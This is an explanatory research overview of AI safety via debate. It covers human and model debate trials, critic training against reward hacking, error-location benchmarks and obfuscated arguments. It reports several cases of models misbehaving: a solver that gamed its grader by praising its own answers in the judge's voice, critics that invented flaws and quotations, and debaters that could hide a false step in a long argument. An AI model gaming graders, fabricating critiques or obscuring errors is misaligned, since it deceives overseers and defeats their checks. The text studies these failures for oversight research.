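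With four random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits. In debates with four pixels, the honest player won 85.2% of the time. With six pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits without debate, and the honest player won 88.9% of debates. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could wait to see which wrong digit the judge came to favour, the honest player won only 59.7% of debates with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

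The players could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves with a search program that could consult the judge freely. They had a better view of the image than the judge did, which may be a poor substitute for better reasoning. The most useful finding is how much worse the liar did when it committed to its story early.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, because a false account of one patch soon conflicted with the patches around it.

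### Trials with people, and the rules they led to

Lying was much easier in debates about physics. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people stood in for the models. Two debaters understood the problem, and one had to defend a wrong answer to a judge who knew little physics. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. The free-text debates didn't work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour and could question the debaters.

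The team then changed the rules to deal with each failure as it appeared. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the failures and repairs up to the end of 2020.

The first problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or answering with questions of their own. A more careful judge would not have solved this because, as Barnes told Filan, someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In the 2019 version, each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objects to the other's claims. The other debater must concede or contest each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. Both debaters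 must build their own case because the team had noticed that a debater who only attacked tended to get stuck in the other's framing of the problem.

Debating in rounds let a debater mislead using only true claims, because the honest debater had to choose a claim to dispute and none was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer to the larger question is better, given the subclaims and their answers. A reviewer who accepts that every test passes can now dispute the inference that the change is therefore safe. They chose the word "better" because some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and they give the example of the claim that the king of France is bald, when France has no king.

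Shifting meanings were harder to deal with. Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The correct total is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The debater can adopt whichever meaning protects the part under attack. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice and the air inside it, and sometimes only the ice. The honest debater could rarely explain the switch to the judge in a few hundred characters.

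Cross-examination fixes this by saving a copy of each debater immediately after it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since, so it can't choose its answer to fit the attack. If it always says that "between" excludes 5, the opponent disputes the second count. If its answers vary, the opponent can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge two answers that conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their work on doubly-efficient debate that querying a saved copy of a language model only requires running the model again without the later messages. In the human trials, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original statement could answer in place of a saved copy.

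Barnes told Filan that she had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. That would have worked like the liar's early commitment in the digit experiment, but an argument can branch in too many ways for anyone to write them all down. A saved copy commits the debater only to the details that someone asks about. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which a yes answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Again, the debaters need unlimited computing power. (*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the word "cross-examination" for something else, the procedure with the logic gates.)

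The practical evidence for cross-examination is several worked examples in which it seemed to help. The method relies on the opponent being able to predict what the saved copy will say, which is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues worry that it rewards a model for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own earlier copies. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle.

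Someone also has to choose the subclaim for the next round. A debater may know where the mistake is, but the judge would have to guess. The team tried choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences, but a dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever its preference was chosen, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. Endless draws would make debate as useless as wrong verdicts would. Under the revised rule, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next subclaim. If neither offers to, the debate ends, and if both do, one is picked at random. An honest debater that knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and regain them by winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without ever reaching a mistake in the honest argument.

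Probabilities needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating its real belief. Their rule compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true ones, or about 2 in total, and loses about 5.3 points on each of the two false ones, or about 10.6 in total.

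The last change to the rules handles subclaims that depend on each other. Suppose a function returned a wrong value last night. The coding model claims that production runs the documented version of a library, and that the function works with that version. The reviewing model can tell from the wrong value that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it gives each claim a 50% chance of being true, it appears to accept a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, it judges the second claim on the assumption that the first is true. It can then give the first claim 50% and the second 0%, which shows that it rejects the combination.

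In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Judges had five minutes to rule on the final round. Barnes and Christiano report that prospective judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real problems would still be hard for them.

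### The code change in three rounds

Suppose a coding model and a reviewing model use these rules to debate whether a change is safe to merge, and a model loses half a point for choosing the next subclaim.

In the first round, the coding model offers its three earlier subclaims, about correct functions, private data and undoing the change. The reviewing model accepts the last two and agrees that the change would be safe if all three were true. But it disputes the first, claiming that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and it gives up half a point to make that the next question.

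In the second round, the coding model defends the function with two subclaims: production runs the documented version of the library, and the function returns the right value with that version. The reviewing model suspects that the overnight batch jobs, which also call the function, run an older version. It queries the copy of the coding model saved at that moment to find out whether "production" includes those jobs. If the answer were no, the version claim could be true without showing that the function works in the batch jobs, and the reviewing model could dispute the inference. The answer is yes, so the reviewing model gives up another half point to dispute the version claim.

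In the third round, the models estimate the chance that the batch jobs run the documented version. The coding model says 99% and the reviewing model says 10%. Neither spends points to continue, so the human looks up the version number and finds that the jobs run the older version. The scoring rule puts the reviewing model 4.5 points ahead, which is more than the one point it had spent. If it had been bluffing and the version had matched the documentation, it would have lost 2.3 points in addition to that one.

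Most of the narrowing here came from two rules. The rounds replaced each question with a smaller one, and the charge left the choice to the model that expected to win by going further. The scoring rule also helped because it penalized exaggeration, so a large gap between the stated probabilities was likely to reflect a real disagreement. Cross-examination, the question about the inference, and conditional answers only stop a debater from avoiding a crux. Fixing the meaning of "production" would not have helped a reviewing model that did not know the library was the problem.

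The models also don't have to come to believe the same thing. Settling a double crux changes someone's mind, but in a debate, the rules simply award the whole debate to whoever wins the last subclaim. The coding model might know which version the batch jobs run and still dispute it to the end if it has some chance of persuading the judge.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, and therefore to accept anything both debaters agree on. This makes judging easier, because the judge can look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments, but it doesn't protect against the agreement trap. Even an honest opponent has to know which subclaim to dispute. None of the revised rules could ensure this once dishonest debaters in the trials began making arguments whose false step neither side could find.

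## Whether trained critics point at real errors

Suppose the reviewing model objects to the code change, claiming that a function rounds a number wrongly, when the rounding is fine and the fault is the library version. If the human rejects the change, the verdict is right, but the critique has led the programmers to look for the fault in the wrong place. An experiment that counts only right verdicts would record this debate as a success.

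Most experiments with language models as debaters count judges' verdicts or measure whether training with debate improved the model's answers. Far fewer check whether the critic named the actual error, which an overseer needs in order to find the disputed claim.

### Training a model against a critic

Developers often train a model by having another model grade its answers. After enough training, the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its grades keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent it. The team trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and judged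 eight times whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of judgments that the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, saying that its own solution was correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

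These figures describe final answers, and the critiques themselves were much less impressive. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. This happened both when it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions and when it was instructed to make the strongest case against every solution, because it was rewarded only for rejection. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution.

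Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded rejection because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs with no limit on the visible critique's length, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. The limits may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors, which can take more than 150 words.

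The critic sometimes pointed to the real error. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, given that a cubic equation has three positive solutions. It chose the lowest value that passed a test of the curve's slope and assumed that the equation then had three solutions. The critic replied that the equation has only one real solution at that value, so the claimed minimum can't occur. The critic was right, as plotting the cubic shows. However, Kenton and colleagues present this case as an illustration, and they didn't measure how often the critic's objections were right.

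The rules gave the critic little reason to be precise, because the judge decided only whether the final answer was right. A solution can contain a false step and still end with the right number, so a judge who accepted that a step was false still had to work out whether the answer was wrong, which is harder than checking the step. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. They also tried having the solver write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

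In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its bad arguments. When the team instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

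A similar experiment in July 2026 showed a sharper contrast between good answers and bad critiques. It used debaters built on Qwen3-30B, a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and easier competition problems. Debate training produced more accurate solutions than training against the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. When the critic spoke twice, however, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The same tactic also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly. Solutions could still improve because the judge remained more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, even when it rejected most of both. Each set of rules was tested in only one training run, and Kenton and colleagues point out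 that the model could already solve most of these problems before training.

### Critics that nobody has trained to win

Training is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it by selecting among sampled outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. Qwen3.6-35B then scored each solution alongside each of its critiques. Picking the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates a solver trained to win, and picking the critique that lowers a solution's score most imitates a trained critic.

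On the programming problems, selecting more strongly by the judge's score alone made the selected solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Replacing the ordinary critiques with the most damaging ones made almost no further difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the Lean problems, letting the solver think for longer helped more than debate did.

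These critics sometimes found the real error and still failed to persuade the judge. Sonnet had no private reasoning in this experiment, so it often listed several supposed flaws in its critique and withdrew each before reaching a real one. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge was suspicious of everything the critic wrote.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts, again without training any model. One model answered programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. A critic then agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the first model argued for its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge on a scale that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

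The critic raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. When Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, the gain was 14.0 points with one prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. The critic did not raise the score when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B or when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, and both failed in the other two. For example, the gpt-oss judge did its own check in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings can't show whether the conditions themselves matter or just accompany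 more capable models, but both are easy to measure before anyone relies on a critic.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and later replies changed nothing. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a reply from the solver helped only when they had weakened the judge. These results don't fit well with the idea that debate works by narrowing a dispute over several rounds. But the judge in these experiments could see the entire problem and answer, and one good counterexample is often enough to refute a program. Narrowing should matter for arguments too long for any judge to take in at once, which none of these experiments tested.

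The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were not trained to win and could agree with an answer. They mostly erred by failing to object, whereas the trained critics at DeepMind rarely conceded.

### Whether it matters if the critic lies

Brown-Cohen and Kenton answer complaints about the critic's conduct by pointing out that developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. The evidence partly supports them, since the solutions improved in both training experiments despite many bad critiques.

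This reply doesn't help an overseer who wants to know what is wrong with a particular answer. Even after debate training, the DeepMind model got about a quarter of new problems wrong. If a critic objected to every solution, about a quarter of the solutions it objected to would be wrong, so the overseer would learn nothing from its objection. The step it named would be informative only if it named false steps more often than sound ones. Otherwise, the overseer would have to check one invented flaw after another and lose the time that narrowing the dispute was supposed to save.

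Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest running the full debate occasionally after training, to catch misbehaviour in a model already in use. Developers would then have to keep the critic, so its honesty would matter again. Brown-Cohen and Kenton list the critic's attempts to manipulate the judge among the main problems they want to solve.

### Finding the first wrong step

Some mathematics benchmarks directly test whether a model can locate an error. The model receives a numbered solution and must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fail: accepting a faulty solution, rejecting a sound one, and rejecting a faulty one at the wrong step. A test that scores only whether the model accepts or rejects the solution would count the third as a success.

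In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 scored 89.5 out of 100 at deciding whether a whole solution was correct, but 69.7 at finding the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5 on the same two tasks. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

Newer models show a similar gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested them on 350 olympiad-style proofs that GPT-4o wrote and experts marked. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of proofs. A sound proof that the model accepts counts as a success in both of the first two columns.

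| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right step | Rejected at the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 309 | 253 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 312 | 251 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 290 | 248 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 249 | 168 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 328 | 285 | 43 |

FaithSieve, the method in the last row, splits each written step into smaller inferences and has the model mark the suspicious ones. It then checks some of these with arithmetic software or Lean, and uses a Lean result only if a separate check finds that the formal statement matches the original claim. This safeguard is meant to catch the translation errors described earlier. When Wang and colleagues loosened it, GPT-5.4 found the right answer for 248 proofs, fewer than it did with no help. Without the smaller inferences, the number fell to 213. The full method still leaves 65 failures, and in 43 of them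 the model correctly rejects the proof but points to the wrong step.

The results in physics are worse. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight models to check 237 solutions to very hard physics questions. On average, the models were 64% accurate at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, where guessing would give 50%, and they named the exact first error in only 26% of the faulty ones. Telling them the correct final answer raised these figures to 80% and 38%. Some models did better than average. Claude Fable 5, for example, was 84% accurate at detecting faulty solutions without being told the answer.

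Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false information about the answer. The models rejected sound solutions far more often when those solutions conflicted with the supposedly correct answer. In 83% of these new rejections, they marked a particular step as wrong, although the experts had found no errors in any step. False information also led models to accept flawed solutions. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without being given the answer. When told that the solution's wrong answer was correct, the model accepted the solution in 98 of those cases.

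A model that has reason to think an answer is wrong can describe a precise error that doesn't exist. A critic rewarded for getting answers rejected has a stronger incentive to do the same. An objection's precision is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

The task is difficult partly because the first wrong step isn't always well defined. In a pilot study, pairs of trained annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. This ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' low scores. Accepting an adjacent step as correct raised their scores no more than it would have raised the scores of random guesses. On the 19 faulty solutions where the human annotators, the AI annotators and the final label all agreed, the models identified the right step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it.

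The first wrong step may also not be a crux. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. In 22 of them, the error was in a line of thought that the solver later dropped or repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation too minor to affect the answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer needs, because its experts mark the first fatal error in a proof separately from recoverable errors. It also uses the experts' written comments to test whether a model has found the right mathematical flaw, not just reached the right verdict.

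### Checking the critique

If critics invent errors, another model can check each reported error before it reaches the overseer. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify that does this. One component looks for possible errors by splitting a solution in two, splitting each part again, and examining every piece as well as the whole. It must search everywhere because it has no second account to compare with the first, as refereed delegation does. A second component takes one reported error at a time and decides whether it is serious, minor or not real. The system rejects a solution if it confirms at least one serious error.

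Judging a named error was much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level mathematics problems, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 when judging named errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is some of the best evidence that narrowing a dispute helps a weak judge. The critic has to name the error because a vague warning that the solution is flawed would still leave the judge to assess the whole solution.

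Nie and colleagues mainly measured verdicts on whole solutions. They wanted to spare human experts from reading bad solutions without discarding the rare good ones, so they compared methods at the same low rate of wrongly rejecting valid solutions. OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than a vote among repeated judgments did, and 57% fewer after they trained the second component. They deliberately used relatively weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. There is also some direct evidence that OSVerify can locate errors. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and researchers confirmed errors it had identified in their published papers.

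*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a similar check during training. The model learns both to write proofs and to find problems in them, and a step called meta-verification checks whether the reported problems exist. Without this step, a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts could reject a bad proof by citing an imaginary flaw and still receive the full reward. Meta-verification greatly reduced the number of imaginary flaws. This also matters because the model is trained to fix the problems it finds before giving its final proof, and fixing an imaginary flaw does not help.

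The same arrangement works outside mathematics. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests AI agents that operate mobile phones. A detector looks through screenshots and actions for the agent's first mistake, and a verifier checks each candidate against what then appeared on the screen. The verifier raised the share of reported mistakes that were real from 87.2% to 90.8%. But the system still found only about half of the mistakes, because the verifier can't add mistakes that the detector missed.

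## Obfuscated arguments: decompositions that hide the false step

Human experts had already found the errors that critics missed in those tests. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, in which even whoever made an argument cannot find the error in it. They had encountered this problem in their physics debates, and none of their rules fixed it.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know that some step must be false. But only a few steps are false, neither debater knows which, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. An honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong, which gives the judge nothing to rule on.

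*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, still treats obfuscated arguments as an open problem and notes that an opponent facing one can do no better than guess. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls them the main way a debate could reach a different verdict from a full check of every step. A similar problem arises when the overseer splits the question, because the model may be unable to answer some of the parts.

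### Flaws that the author knows about

In one unsafe code change, the coding model knows that the overnight batch jobs run an older library and leaves this out of its argument. In another, an example from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

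An equally able opponent is a good defence against the concealed library version. Irving explains in a comment on the post that the debaters are meant to be the same model, or very similar ones, so the opponent shares the author's knowledge and mental shortcuts. If the opponent can also read the author's reasoning, or the material the author worked from, the author shouldn't be able to hide a flaw it knows about. A much stronger author, or one with a very different design, could still hide such a flaw.

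With the giant function, the opponent gains little from knowing everything the author knows, because the author doesn't know where the bugs are. Neither reading the author's reasoning nor questioning a saved copy of the author will reveal them. A dishonest model is therefore harder to catch if it never learns where its own argument goes wrong.

### Factoring a large number

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, and it is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. Suppose two models debate whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself.

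The honest model runs a standard test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. It then proves in two steps that the test never wrongly calls a number composite, first showing that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies this result. The dishonest model also argues in two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. It picks *X* so that the two claims look equally likely.

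The honest model can determine that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't identify which. If it could always tell which side of *X* contained a factor, it could keep halving the range and factor the number in about a thousand steps. The dishonest model can likewise claim that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong and that it can't identify which.

The dishonest model can also divide the range into many intervals at the start, as in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, and claim that none contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has to check the intervals one by one.

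Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest model could explain that checking the proof about the test is far easier than factoring, so if nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. Failing to find a factor doesn't similarly suggest that none exists, because factoring is so hard. Judges could learn to recognise arguments like the dishonest one, and the rules could ban them. But other obfuscated arguments may look more like ordinary reasoning, and even mathematicians have sometimes believed a faulty proof for years.

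### A construction with exactly one false leaf

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can divide the doubt among many steps, leaving as little in each as it likes. In the example, "A ⇒ F" means "if A then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. It asserts two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Because F is false, A ⇒ F is true exactly when A is false, so exactly one of the subclaims is false.

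The debater now has to defend each subclaim in turn. To defend a subclaim P, the debater picks a new statement B, again with even odds of being true, and asserts B ⇒ P and (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P. The first means that P is true or B is false, and the second means that P is true or B is true. If P is true, both assertions are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false.

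Splitting a true claim therefore produces two true claims, and splitting a false claim produces one true and one false. Since the first split leaves exactly one false claim, so does every later split. The table shows the four leaves after two splits, with B used to defend A and C used to defend A ⇒ F.

| Leaf | False only when |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
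| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

One of these four conditions must hold, and no two can hold together.

The later splits need their awkward form to keep false claims from multiplying. If the debater defended every P with just B and B ⇒ P, a true P could rest on a false B, and new false claims would appear at each level. After ten levels, about a third of the leaves would be false, and a few random checks would almost certainly find one.

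A properly constructed argument with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. Ten random checks find it about 1% of the time, and an even chance requires 512 checks. The rule that lets a debater give up half a point to choose the next subclaim doesn't help, because an opponent that guesses at all ten levels loses five points for one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false leaf. The rule about conditional answers lets the opponent state that A and A ⇒ F can't both be true, but the opponent still can't identify which one is false.

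The example gets the counting right but only assumes that the false leaf is hard to find. Anyone who could tell whether A is true would know which half of the tree contained the false leaf, and ten such answers would locate it. A practical obfuscated argument therefore has to break statements that the debaters can't settle into leaves that a judge can check. The factoring argument does this, because anyone can test a small enough interval by division.

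Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build an obfuscated argument in ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and have enough content that anyone who wrongly accepted it could use it to support the answer. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends each claim by the same method. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily argue for a false conclusion.

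### What happened in the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees of this kind for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could have built one for every physics question they were studying. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions beneath it are supposed to establish its own dishonest answer. They knew of no easier way to find the flaw than checking every node, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half contained it.

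This is suggestive evidence from a small team. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at it. She added that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look suspicious to her, since an argument from energy is usually simpler, but she would have no such instinct in quantum physics. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The trees show that skilled people can write arguments that their own colleagues struggle to refute, but not how often this is possible or whether a model would learn to do it.

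The team also saw the tactic in debates without structured rounds. It was harder to tell how much the tactic helped dishonest debaters there, because they could also evade the question.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge who rejected every long argument whose steps all have to hold would often reject honest arguments too. Two honest trees for the physics problems had about 30 nodes each with less than half of either written out. Another, for a problem with three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, and would then have to reorganise that part of the argument. In the two 30-node trees, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes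 and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The judge sees much the same thing whether an argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a complicated argument and says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. The other says that there must be a flaw somewhere but can't point to it. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that an argument of 1,024 steps is sound or has one false step. If the judge checks ten random steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.2%. After 512 correct steps, it is only 67%.

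An honest debater could escape this problem by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But that claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know from long experience that the claim is true but be unable to turn that experience into an argument.

Honest experts often give arguments that don't reflect how they reached their beliefs, so this mismatch also can't reliably expose a dishonest debater. Experts use concepts that a layperson lacks, and they trust these concepts because the concepts have worked before. To persuade a layperson, an expert may have to construct a much longer argument along different lines, and may not be able to find the mistakes in it. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more questions on which an expert can reasonably be 90% confident than questions on which the expert could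 justify that confidence to a layperson with a written argument.

For a language model, the concepts come from training. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. In a debate, the model could claim one success rate for the first half of the data and another for the second. Its opponent could dispute either figure and keep halving the data until it reached a single example. In practice, neither model would have a record of how well the rule had done on each part. The honest model would be unable to defend a true claim about its own training, even though the claim can be split into checkable pieces.

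Completeness means that a true claim can be defended successfully, and soundness means that a false claim gets caught. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated would preserve soundness but also reject many true answers. Barnes has said that this is why she always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem.

### Arguing about the argument

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels messy and another feels clean. Debate is bad at establishing this kind of knowledge, so the second debate could get stuck for the same reason as the first.

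*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a test that doesn't rely on intuition. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes and queries a fresh copy of the dishonest model on whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The opponent can check the answer because it chose the primes, and the copy can't distinguish this product from the original number. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the judge learns that the model claims to be able to answer such questions when it can't.

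The test requires the opponent to create problems with the answer already built in, which isn't always possible. For instance, if the dishonest model makes claims about which inputs produce one particular hash, the opponent can't easily create an example, because finding even one such input is hard. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that the judge would then need proof that the new problem was as hard as the old one, and that nobody knew how to state this condition in a useful form.

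### Assuming that every bad argument has a rebuttal

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to justify debate without a tree of subclaims. It assumes that every bad argument has what Demski calls a defeater, an explanation that would show a person why the argument is bad, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The judge scores each turn as if nobody would answer it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous turn gains one point, and the other debater loses two. If honest defeaters are easy to find, a debater with nothing true to say should concede, because it will probably lose more points than it gains by making a false objection.

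An obfuscated argument satisfies this assumption, since naming its false leaf would defeat it, but it still wins because neither debater can find that leaf. The proposal therefore needs defeaters that debaters can find with reasonable effort. After a long exchange in the comments with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Demski accepted that the argument for the proposal relies on convincing lies being harder to find than honest replies, and that it would be difficult to become confident of this.

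Demski also gives an example of a debater who responds to a demand for a rebuttal by making the same demand. One debater correctly derives that 2 + 2 = 4. The other says that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which step of the correct derivation is wrong, the second debater says it doesn't know and asks which of its own steps is wrong. The error is easy to point out here, because 2 + 3 is 5. But if the second debater keeps supporting each false step with further steps, the honest debater has to follow the argument down a tree that may never end.

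In the same comments, one of the designers of the OpenAI debate rules objected that judges who can't trust unchallenged claims may need exponentially many debates to get one good answer. The designer also thought that realistic debaters probably couldn't take debate beyond NP, the class of problems in which a yes answer has a proof short enough to check efficiently. Demski had claimed to cover only questions of roughly this kind, such as finding a short route through a list of cities. The proposal may work for those questions, but the overseer needs help with answers whose full justification is too long to read.

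### Writing the whole argument out

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write complete arguments before the debate. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text and point out contradictions or unsupported statements. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. However, it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so it gives up the original hope that a short debate could settle a question whose full argument is exponentially long. It reduces the problems that debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which an efficient randomized program can check a written proof of manageable length.

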